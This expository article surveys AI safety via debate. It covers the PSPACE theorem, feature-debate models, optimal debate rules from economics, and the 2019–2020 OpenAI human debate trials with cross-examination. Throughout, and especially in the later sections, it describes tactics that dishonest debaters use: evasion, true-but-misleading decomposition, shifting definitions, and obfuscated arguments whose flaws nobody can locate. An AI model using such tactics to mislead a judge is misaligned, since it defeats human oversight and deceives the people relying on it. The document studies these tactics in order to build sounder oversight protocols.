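# Theoretical obstacles to AI safety via debate, and the protocols proposed to overcome them

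## How debate is meant to work, and how it differs from an interactive proof

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and the AI systems are trained on the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors.

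A common way to train a system on human preferences is to have people rate its outputs, which works as long as they can tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose an AI agent submits a study in quantitative social science. The agent computed statistics for hundreds of subgroups and wrote up the most surprising one, but nothing in the paper reveals this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to explain why direct rating breaks down. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be misleading. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and its reply may also be flawed. Debate lets this exchange continue until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle.

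### The rules and the hope behind them

In the 2018 game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. In most later protocols, Alice makes and defends a claim, and Bob challenges it.

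Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists the other merits of the two places. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it.

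Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters through self-play, the way the program AlphaZero learned Go and chess. One network can play both sides, which keeps the debaters equal in strength, and each improvement in Alice gives Bob a harder opponent. A weak judge might be enough, just as a novice who could never find a professional's Go moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

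Debate depends on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, one can hope that honesty wins at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting, and they also offer a theorem for an idealized setting.

### Interactive proofs and the tree of claims

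The theorem comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. The exchange needs two properties. Completeness means that a prover who follows the rules can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small probability.

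*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) carries both properties over to debate. It fixes two numbers, c above one half and s below it. For a true claim, an honest Alice must obtain the verdict "true" with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. For a false claim, an honest Bob must keep the probability of that verdict to at most s, whatever Alice does. The second condition is a large change from the classical definition, in which the verifier's own checks guarantee soundness. In a debate, soundness depends on Bob, so the judge has no such guarantee if Bob plays badly.

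Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time (that is, fast) judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the computation takes exponentially long. An example is whether a player can force a win in a board game with a reasonable limit on moves.

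The proof is short. One can write any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating quantifiers,

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where q is the question and H is a quick check. In words: there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, such that the check comes out true. Let Alice choose the x's that follow "there is" and Bob those that follow "for every". If the statement is true, Alice has a way to win against any Bob. If it is false, Bob has a way to win against any Alice.

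In a simple debate, Alice and Bob take turns choosing left or right, with Alice going first, until they have made ten choices. The possible choices form a tree with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, each a small statement that the judge can check. Alice claims that she can reach a true leaf whatever Bob does. A full written plan for winning would contain 32 leaves, one for each way Bob might make his five choices. In the debate, they reach one leaf, and the judge checks only that leaf. With a hundred choices, the tree would have about 10³⁰ leaves, and the judge would still check only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same descent on logical circuits and counts the bits the judge has to read. In the ten-choice example, the judge reads eleven bits, ten for the choices and one for the leaf.

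Debate saves the judge work by requiring more of the debaters. Before her first choice, Alice has to know which half of the tree, 512 leaves, is good for her. Bob faces the same problem on his turns. Suppose that the claim is false, and that at each of Bob's five turns only one branch still lets him refute it. If he can't tell the branches apart and flips a coin each time, he will choose correctly all five times in one of 32 debates on average. In the other 31, an able Alice wins with a false claim. The verdict on one leaf is good evidence about the other 1,023 only if both players knew which branches were good for them.

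The same descent works for claims with more content, as in an example from Irving and colleagues. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If Alice says there are 173, she must also say how many of them lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and after ten rounds she is defending a false statement about whether a single number is prime. Splitting a claim into subclaims whose truth values settle it is called decomposition. A recursive debate keeps splitting claims this way, following one subclaim at each step, until it reaches one that a human can judge.

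### Why human judgment calls for a second debater

A single prover can convince a quick verifier of any true PSPACE statement. Adi Shamir proved this in 1992, and the theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Although one prover is enough, the way the theorem is proved gives a reason to keep Bob.

The parties first rewrite the statement as arithmetic. "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Variables that stood for 0 or 1 may now take any value in a large finite field, such as the remainders after division by a large prime. The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at at most 10 points, so in a field with 1,000,003 elements a random test misses a false claim at most about one time in 100,000.

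This rewriting needs a formula, and nobody has one for human judgment. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn, where one instruction is to leave out every study with clear methodological flaws. An expert can look at a study and say whether it has such flaws. But the arithmetic also requires answers for studies whose encoding has a value like 417 where a 0 or a 1 belongs, and nobody can ask an expert about those.

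Theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle, a function from bit strings to 0 or 1 that any party can query in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. A result relativizes if it still holds when every party can query such an oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the debate theorem does. The rest of their paper looks for ways to manage with one prover, although a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that one prover is not enough for computations in general.

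In the tree game, the players choose branches and the check H runs once, at the end. The argument still holds if H consults a human, because it doesn't require anyone to rewrite H or look inside it. This is possible because debate relies on a second debater who wants to win to expose a liar, whereas Shamir's protocol uses random test points.

In this model, a debater's query to the oracle represents the AI system's own prediction of what a human would answer, while a person answers the judge's queries. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count only the judge's queries as human effort, so the debaters can work through a long computation while people settle a few of its steps.

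### Where debate departs from a classical interactive proof

The specification of a classical interactive proof includes a procedure for the honest prover, and the theorem describes what happens when a prover follows it. Nobody can write down such a procedure for an honest debater. Training pushes both debaters towards whatever wins, so the rules of the debate have to make honesty the winning strategy. Game theory has several ways to state this requirement, and two of them matter for the protocols that theorists have proposed.

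A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the opponent does. The table below uses invented figures. Each cell gives Alice's chance of winning, and Bob wins otherwise.

| | Bob checks honestly | Bob bluffs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice tells the truth | 90% | 95% |
| Alice lies | 10% | 60% |

Whatever the other does, Alice does better by telling the truth and Bob does better by checking honestly, so neither needs to know anything about the other.

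Now suppose Alice can hide a lie in either half of a long argument, and Bob has time to check only one half.

| | Bob checks the first half | Bob checks the second half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice tells the truth | 90% | 90% |
| Alice lies in the first half | 10% | 95% |
| Alice lies in the second half | 95% | 10% |

Bob has no dominant strategy here, because which half he should check depends on where Alice lies. Alice has none either. If Bob always checks the first half, she does better by lying in the second half than by telling the truth. But if Alice must commit first and Bob responds to her choice, each lie leaves her with 10%, so she commits to the truth. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses the strategy that gives her the highest payoff when the follower plays a best response to it. An approximate version allows each player to fall short of the best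 payoff by a small amount α.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) relies on this weaker concept because it constructs the honest Bob through repeated play against a particular Alice, so Alice must commit first. Li and colleagues hold that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice. One reason to expect this is that the opponent is poor and keeps changing early in training, and if honesty is a dominant strategy, a debater has reason to be honest even then. Li and colleagues also distinguish worst-case guarantees, which hold for each question, from average-case guarantees, which hold over a distribution of questions and allow lies to succeed on a small fraction of them.

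Even with the right incentives, training may not reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then, for lack of practice, forget how to refute lies, so the first debater to lie again wins.

Another difference is the debaters' computing power. The 2018 theorem assumes it is unlimited, which the prover-estimator paper calls too strong. A laptop can count the primes below 1,024, but nobody can count those below 10¹⁰⁰. If Bob's computing power is limited, he may know that an argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it. Self-play matches the debaters' strength, which prevents Alice from outclassing Bob, but he still has to work out which branch to take.

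The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who is limited but makes no errors. In practice, people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges or giving more weight to those who judge better. The oracle model does not remove the difficulty, because it treats human answers as the standard of correctness, and a mistake that people make consistently therefore counts as the right answer. Under the theorems, debate reaches the verdict that unlimited human scrutiny would have reached, which may be false.

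Finally, the length of a debate is a much bigger problem in practice than in theory. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The judge can get by with reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that 23 bits are enough for a circuit of about a million gates. In that protocol, however, Alice first writes down the value of every gate, and both debaters have unlimited computing power.

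The one experiment in the 2018 paper severely limited the length of the debate. Two debaters argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when they were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule accuracy in the debates fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters were search procedures with full access to the judge, and they could not fake a pixel, so the experiment tested only their choice of what to show. The lies that still succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s, probably because the rules allowed only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot that would have ruled out an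 8.

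## Feature debates: what is lost when each side can show only a few facts

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. In the debates, each side chose its pixels after simulating 10,000 continuations per move, but the judge still treated them as a random sample. The liar could also try nine false digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. Even so, the judge was right far more often than with random pixels, so selection helped the honest side more than it helped the liar.

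In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) examined when selection works this well. They generalized the pixel game into a model called the feature debate.

### The model

A list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, describes the world. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is the value of a function f of these features, also between 0 and 1. This value might be a probability, or 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both debaters see every feature.

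1. The debaters simultaneously give answers a₁ and a₂.
2. A random draw decides who starts. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.
3. The judge, who knows how likely each possible world was at the outset, works out the expected value of f given the 2N revealed features. Call this final belief f̂.
4. Debater 1 scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 scores the same amount with the opposite sign.

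Debaters in this model don't lie about features, because the opponent would point out any false claim and the judge can check one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey define debate error as the distance between the true answer and the higher-scoring debater's answer. Suppose Alice says 0.8, Bob says 0.4 and the judge ends the debate believing 0.7. Alice wins because her answer is closer to the judge's belief. If the true answer is 0.5, the debate error is 0.3.

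The scoring rule rewards debaters for predicting what the judge will believe, so the debate finds the truth only if the exchange moves the judge's belief there. The debater who gave the higher answer tries to raise that belief, and the other tries to lower it. If both play optimally, the belief ends at one of two values, depending on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between these two values, so the worst possible error is the distance from the truth to the farther one.

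### When a few features are enough

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate always leads to the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of those features alone. This is no longer guaranteed when the answer depends on N + 1 features.

Suppose each side may reveal five features, and the question is whether all six parts of a machine work, which they do. Alice shows five working parts, and Bob spends his turns on irrelevant features. The judge has to guess about the sixth part, and ends with a belief of 0.5 if half of all such parts work, or 0.01 if only 1% do. Both debaters foresee this and give that figure as their answer. Since the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.5 or 0.99. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because proving a "yes" requires showing all six parts, even though a single broken part would have proved a "no".

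Now suppose the question is whether the number of working parts is odd. If each part has a 50% chance of working, the judge's belief stays at 50% until the last of the six parts is revealed, which either debater can prevent. If parts rarely work, the judge becomes confident but keeps changing sides. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of working, but all six of these do. The judge's belief in "odd" starts at 6%, jumps to 95% after one working part is revealed, falls to 4% after two and rises to 97% after three, so whoever speaks last wins.

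A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's turns. Suppose Alice has a sound case for the result of a laboratory study, and Bob reveals that one batch of samples was contaminated. Alice can reply that the laboratory replaced the batch, but this uses one of her turns. Kovařík and Carey build this into f by adding pairs of features, each made up of an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. They also describe problems that take several replies to answer. If Bob raises five objections that each need two replies, Alice needs ten turns but has only five.

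Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speaking changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The pixel experiment fits this. In four-pixel games where the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. When the liar had to name a digit, the honest debater won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time. But a small gap does not prove that a debate is accurate. In the example of the six working parts, the order makes no difference and the error can still be close to 1.

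Short debates are more accurate when most of the answer depends on a few features. In one version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can change the answer by at most half as much as the one before it. Let L be an upper bound on how much all the features together can change the answer. Kovařík and Carey's proof implies that a debater who reveals the most important digits can limit the judge's error to 11% of L in 15 arguments, and to 0.6% of L in 55, whatever the opponent reveals.

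### One hundred facts, five a side

Many practical questions have no such short list of decisive features. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no facts bear equally on a claim, and that each side may reveal five. Whether 60 of the facts favour the claim or only 40 do, Alice shows five that favour it and Bob shows five that count against it, so the judge sees the same five-to-five split.

Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the facts as though nobody had selected them, but a judge who allows for the selection does no better here. Alice can show five favourable facts if at least 5 of the 100 facts are favourable, and Bob can show five unfavourable ones if at most 95 are. After seeing five facts from each side, the judge can therefore conclude only that between 5 and 95 of the facts are favourable. Longer debates don't help until they are very long. Even if each side could show 40 facts, the judge could not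 tell whether 40 or 60 of the 100 were favourable.

Suppose the facts are independent pieces of evidence and the claim starts at even odds. Each favourable fact multiplies the odds by 1.2, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.2. With 60 facts for the claim and 40 against, the odds should be 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. The judge stays at 50%, both debaters answer 50%, and the debate error is 0.47.

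Kovařík and Carey analyse this kind of debate in general. When the evidence is independent, the order of speaking doesn't matter, because each fact shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount whenever it appears. Each side presents its strongest facts, and the judge's error in log-odds is the difference between the total shifts that each side's omitted facts would have caused. In the example, Alice leaves out 55 facts and Bob leaves out 35.

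The judge can limit this error if each side shows its strongest facts first and the evidence quickly gets weaker. Suppose each side's last fact shifts the odds by a factor of 1.01. Then the 90 facts still unseen could shift them by a factor of at most 1.01⁹⁰, or about 2.4, even if they all pointed the same way. If the last facts each shifted the odds by a factor of 1.2 instead, the limit would be about 13 million, which is too high to be useful.

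People do select evidence when they have the chance. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues had an informed sender choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results matched the main qualitative predictions of their model.

### What the choice of facts gives away

The judge can learn from which facts each side chose to show, as well as from the tally. Economists had worked out how to use this information long before anyone proposed debate for AI. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five aspects of the situation each support one outcome or the other, which gives 32 possible states, and the right choice is the outcome that at least three aspects support. Two debaters know the state and want opposite outcomes.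 They can show only aspects that favour their own side, and the listener has time for just two arguments in total. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the debate rule that leads to the wrong outcome in the fewest states.

If only Alice speaks, and she can win with any two arguments, the listener errs in ten states. A better rule requires both arguments to come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from aspects 4 and 5. If at least three aspects favour Alice, two of them must be in the same group, so she always wins when she should. She wins wrongly in only four states, where exactly two aspects favour her and both are in the same group. If both debaters speak at once with one argument each, the listener errs in five states under the best rule. If Alice speaks and Bob replies, the minimum is three, which the following rule achieves.

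| Alice shows aspect | Bob wins if he replies with |
|---:|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Alice wins wrongly if only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, support her, and she loses wrongly if only 1, 3 and 5 do. Although all five aspects carry equal weight, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other. A debater who replies to aspect 1 with aspect 3 reveals that aspect 2 does not support him, since he would otherwise have used it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has the debaters speak in turn and contains a pair of aspects that do not answer each other.

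Ordinary listeners seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to reply to an opponent who cited an expert report on Tuesday's television programmes. The reports on Wednesday's and Thursday's programmes both favoured the student's side, but there was time to cite only one. About 69% chose Wednesday, which avoids seeming to concede that day.

The same idea recovers some of what the judge lost in the case of the 100 facts. The facts are numbered in random order before the debate, and the judge decides for the side whose fifth fact comes earlier on the list. Alice and Bob then each do best by showing their five earliest favourable facts, so the judge in effect learns which side has a majority among the first nine. With a 60–40 split, this rule gives the right verdict 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the tally alone.

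The judge has to fix such a rule before the debate and make sure the debaters understand it. When Glazer and Rubinstein let the listener decide freely after the debate, the three-mistake outcome remained an equilibrium, but so did a more natural one with seven mistakes. Antic and Chakraborty (2024) find in *Selected Facts* that a receiver who can limit the speaker's choice by deciding in advance which facts are admissible may or may not want to.

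A judge who treats the debaters' choice of facts as evidence may also reach the right verdict from facts that, on their own, have no bearing on the question. In an example from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), no single feature carries any information about an item's class, yet a judge who receives one feature from each debater classifies every item correctly from the combination. A person who looked at either feature alone would not learn why the verdict was right.

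### Claims about the total

Debaters can do much more if they may also make claims about facts they do not show. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a rule for their five-aspect game under which the listener never reaches the wrong conclusion. Alice names three aspects that she says are in her favour, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them is in his, so the listener sees proof of at most one aspect.

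Alice can state how many of the 100 facts favour the claim. Suppose she says 60 when only 40 do. Bob challenges her, and they halve the list as in the prime-counting debate. She says how many of the 60 are among the first 50 facts and how many are among the last 50, Bob picks a false figure, and they repeat the step on that half. After at most seven rounds they reach a single fact that the judge can check. If the total is 60, Alice can answer truthfully throughout, and Bob has no false figure to pick. The judge can therefore tell 60 from 40 by checking some additions and one fact, whereas ten selected facts were not enough. This works because Bob knows all 100 facts and can always find a false figure if Alice gives one.

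Without an opposing debater, a judge could check claims at random. If Alice lists 60 supposedly favourable facts and 20 of them are false, one random check exposes her a third of the time, while Bob can expose her every time. Random checks can be more powerful, depending on how the person being checked is rewarded. *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) studies a receiver who can verify only one dimension of a sender's report, and shows that random verification lets her learn everything in many cases. This works if a good impression on one dimension is worth less to the sender when the others already look good. If it is worth strictly more, the receiver cannot learn everything.

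Kovařík and Carey consider high-level claims critical to the success of debate, but their model leaves them out. The pixel game contained only one such claim, the digit each debater named at the start, and it accounted for much of the accuracy. Irving and colleagues also built a website for a game in which debaters make many more high-level claims. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, discuss it with a judge who cannot see it, and may reveal one pixel each. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in informal play, but they reported no formal results. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, later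 had two vision-language models argue about images before a judge that could read only text. The debates gave better answers than either model did alone, but each model defended only answers it believed, so neither had to lie.

Stating a total settles the matter only if the facts count equally and the judge can check each one. Irving and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which many weak pieces of evidence combine into a strong argument. If refuting one point were enough to win, Bob could defeat a sound argument by attacking its weakest part. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. The judge would then have to decide whether a stated confidence of, say, 60% is too high, and they expect people to find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

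## Debates between people in 2020: ambiguity, misleading framing and cross-examination

In the photograph game, players can settle a dispute by looking at a pixel, which has only one colour. Most disputes, however, depend on the meaning of words, and a debater can change what she means by a word halfway through. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this and other tricks that people used when playing the debate game at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, covers the work that followed, up to December 2020.

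People stood in for the AI systems. The debaters, who included researchers and paid contractors, had studied a physics problem closely, and the judges knew little physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. If a set of debate rules can't get correct answers out of human experts, it is unlikely to get them out of an AI system that knows far more than its judge.

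The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice already displaces its own weight in water. The researchers wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but that the debaters understood. A question about slinkies, the spring toys, caused trouble because nobody on the team could explain what videos showed happening.

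At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and Mechanical Turk workers read the transcripts hurriedly. But the debates remained unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team decided that the rules were at fault. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, so they repeatedly ran debates, looked for what had let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules.

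### Evasion

In the examples that follow, Alice is the dishonest debater and Bob the honest one. During a debate about floating ice, Bob asked Alice whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Alice pretended not to understand, asked what he meant by varying density, and added a question of her own. Judges found it hard to track which questions were still unanswered, and debaters often just repeated the best parts of their cases.

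The team replaced free conversation with rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each writes objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or challenges the other's objections. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. The debate moves to one challenged objection, which becomes the topic of the next round.
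5. When no challenged objections remain, or after a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

Someone has to choose which objection to follow. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that a judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation is sound, whereas the debaters know. But if Alice sometimes gets to choose, she can prolong the debate forever by returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted points from a debater's score for each choice. Suppose a debater loses one point per choice and earns 20 for a win. Bob can choose ten times to reach a real mistake in Alice's argument and still gain ten points. Alice has no mistake to find in Bob's honest argument, so her choices only lower her score.

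They also used the score to discourage overconfidence, a task Irving and colleagues had left to the judge. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98%, and Alice says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the truth the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead have debaters maximize a score that measures how much the evidence favours one of them over the other. If this score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, Alice gains 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases and loses 5.3 in each of the other two, so over 100 debates she gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

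### True claims that mislead

A dishonest debater could also win by dividing up the problem wrongly and then making only true claims. If the debate came to centre on Alice's framework, Bob spent his time attacking it and did worse than when he built his own case. Partly for this reason, both debaters began writing their arguments at the same time.

An example in *Writeup* about counting primes shows how true claims can mislead. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Alice says there are five, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5 itself, both of her supporting claims are true, but she has counted 5 twice. Bob has to pick a claim to attack, but neither is false. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? Bob can move the debate to that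 question and point out the double counting.

Debaters can also avoid losing by arguing about what "true" means. Barnes and Christiano give the old philosophical example "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so calling the sentence true is odd, but calling it false may suggest that he has hair. They avoided such disputes by having the debaters answer a question and asking the judge which answer was better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, a judge can easily prefer "France has no king" to "yes".

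The wording of the physics puzzles could also be unclear. A person called the question-definer settled what it meant. This person knew no more physics than the judges and saw only the debaters' questions about the wording, not the debate.

### Ambiguous terms and cross-examination

The new rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem. Each round takes one claim out of its context, and 250 characters leave little room for definitions.

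In a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub, with a large air bubble inside it, Alice argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms and so displaces 90 litres of water. At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of trapped air are below the waterline. After the air escapes and water fills the hole, 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The ice alone now displaces 20 litres more, but the total displacement is still 90 litres, so nothing spills.

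If Bob denies that the displacement increased, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he denies that an increase would make the water spill, she says she meant the ice and the air together. People often call this a motte-and-bailey argument. Bob can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in so little space.

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that knew nothing of what came later. This became cross-examination:

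1. When Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Bob asks the copy what the statement means.
3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument Bob will attack.
4. Bob attacks the part that is wrong under that meaning.
5. If Alice later uses a different meaning, Bob shows the judge the copy's answer.

Bob can ask the copy the same question several times. If the copy answers at random to keep both meanings open, he can show the judge two contradictory answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater quotes from it.

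In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If it says the ice alone, he replies that more ice under water doesn't mean more water displaced in total. If it says both, he replies that the air escaped rather than sinking. If it refuses to choose, he rephrases the question, and if that fails, he shows the judge the evasive answer. The researchers hoped this would be enough but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

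In the example about primes, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob objects that there are eight. Alice argues in part that five of them are no greater than 10. Bob objects that only four are, and the debate moves to that disagreement. Alice now divides the range at 5, as before, and says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define the phrase using <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. With this definition she no longer counts 5 twice, but her claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range. Bob objects to the claim and quotes the definition, so the judge has only five numbers to check. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have objected that the two claims don't support the total because both count 5.

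Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could go back repeatedly. In another, debaters play in teams of two, and the teammate who answers the question has seen the debate only up to the original statement.

### What the human debates measured

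Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but neither write-up gives a figure to compare with the 90% target. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. Few people took part, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. The team also developed the rules by correcting failures it had seen, so success on similar physics puzzles would be weak evidence that the rules work in other subjects or against tricks nobody had tried.

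The researchers knew they needed tougher opponents. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited people good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Screened judges would have five minutes for the final round. She planned to start with a small pilot, which she expected to expose faults in the set-up. The December update describes the tactics the team had found but does not report how often the honest side won.

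The judges were also helped by being told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, which may not be true in training. A judge who reliably prefers complete honesty to lying may still not prefer a small lie to a big one. In that case, if both AI systems lie early in training, as they well might, neither would have a reason to become more honest.

### Long computations

Cross-examination can also replace information that is too long to include in a debate. Suppose a program runs for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and Alice lies about the result. She describes the computer's memory at the start, halfway through and at the end, and she and Bob repeatedly halve the run as in the prime-counting debate, reaching a single step after 20 rounds. But if the memory holds a million bits, the judge can't read a full description. Alice can describe the halfway point so vaguely that whichever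 half Bob attacks, some interpretation of her description makes that half correct.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for any one bit of the memory at any step. The copies know nothing about the later debate, so if their answers are consistent, they form a complete record of the run. Nobody has to write down this record, which would contain about a trillion bits. Since the result is false, the record must contain a wrong step, and Bob steers the debate to it. One step involves only a few bits. If Alice gives the same bits as her copies, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she gives different ones, Bob shows the judge what a copy said.

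Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examining in this way extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a possibly exponentially long proof of "yes" in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used a form of cross-examination in which one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.

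Like the 2018 theorem, the claim assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob must also know what Alice's copies will answer so that he can steer towards the mistake. Barnes and colleagues argue that two copies of one AI model each know everything the other knows. A reader of *Writeup* objected that each copy might spend its effort on its own side of the argument. In the interview, Barnes describes a setup in which the two debaters share activations, a neural network's intermediate results. This gives Alice a reason to be unpredictable to Bob while still agreeing with her own copies, even though they are all the same model. The researchers suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium and that training could become unstable.

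Without unlimited computing power, Bob may not know which step is wrong. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem, and cross-examination does not solve it. Suppose the debaters can count the primes in a short interval but can only estimate the number in a long one. Alice overstates the total for a long range by eight and spreads the excess so that each half looks plausible. Bob's estimates are too rough for him to identify the wrong half, so he picks one at random each time the range is halved. If the range contains 1,024 short intervals, as few as eight of them may contain an error, and Bob then has less than a 1% chance of reaching one of those eight.

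Barnes ran into the same difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure that this was wrong, since without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, debate is trustworthy only for problems in MA, a class in which a single prover can write a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random numbers. By December 2020, they had found that dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with flaws that neither side could locate, and they had no remedy.

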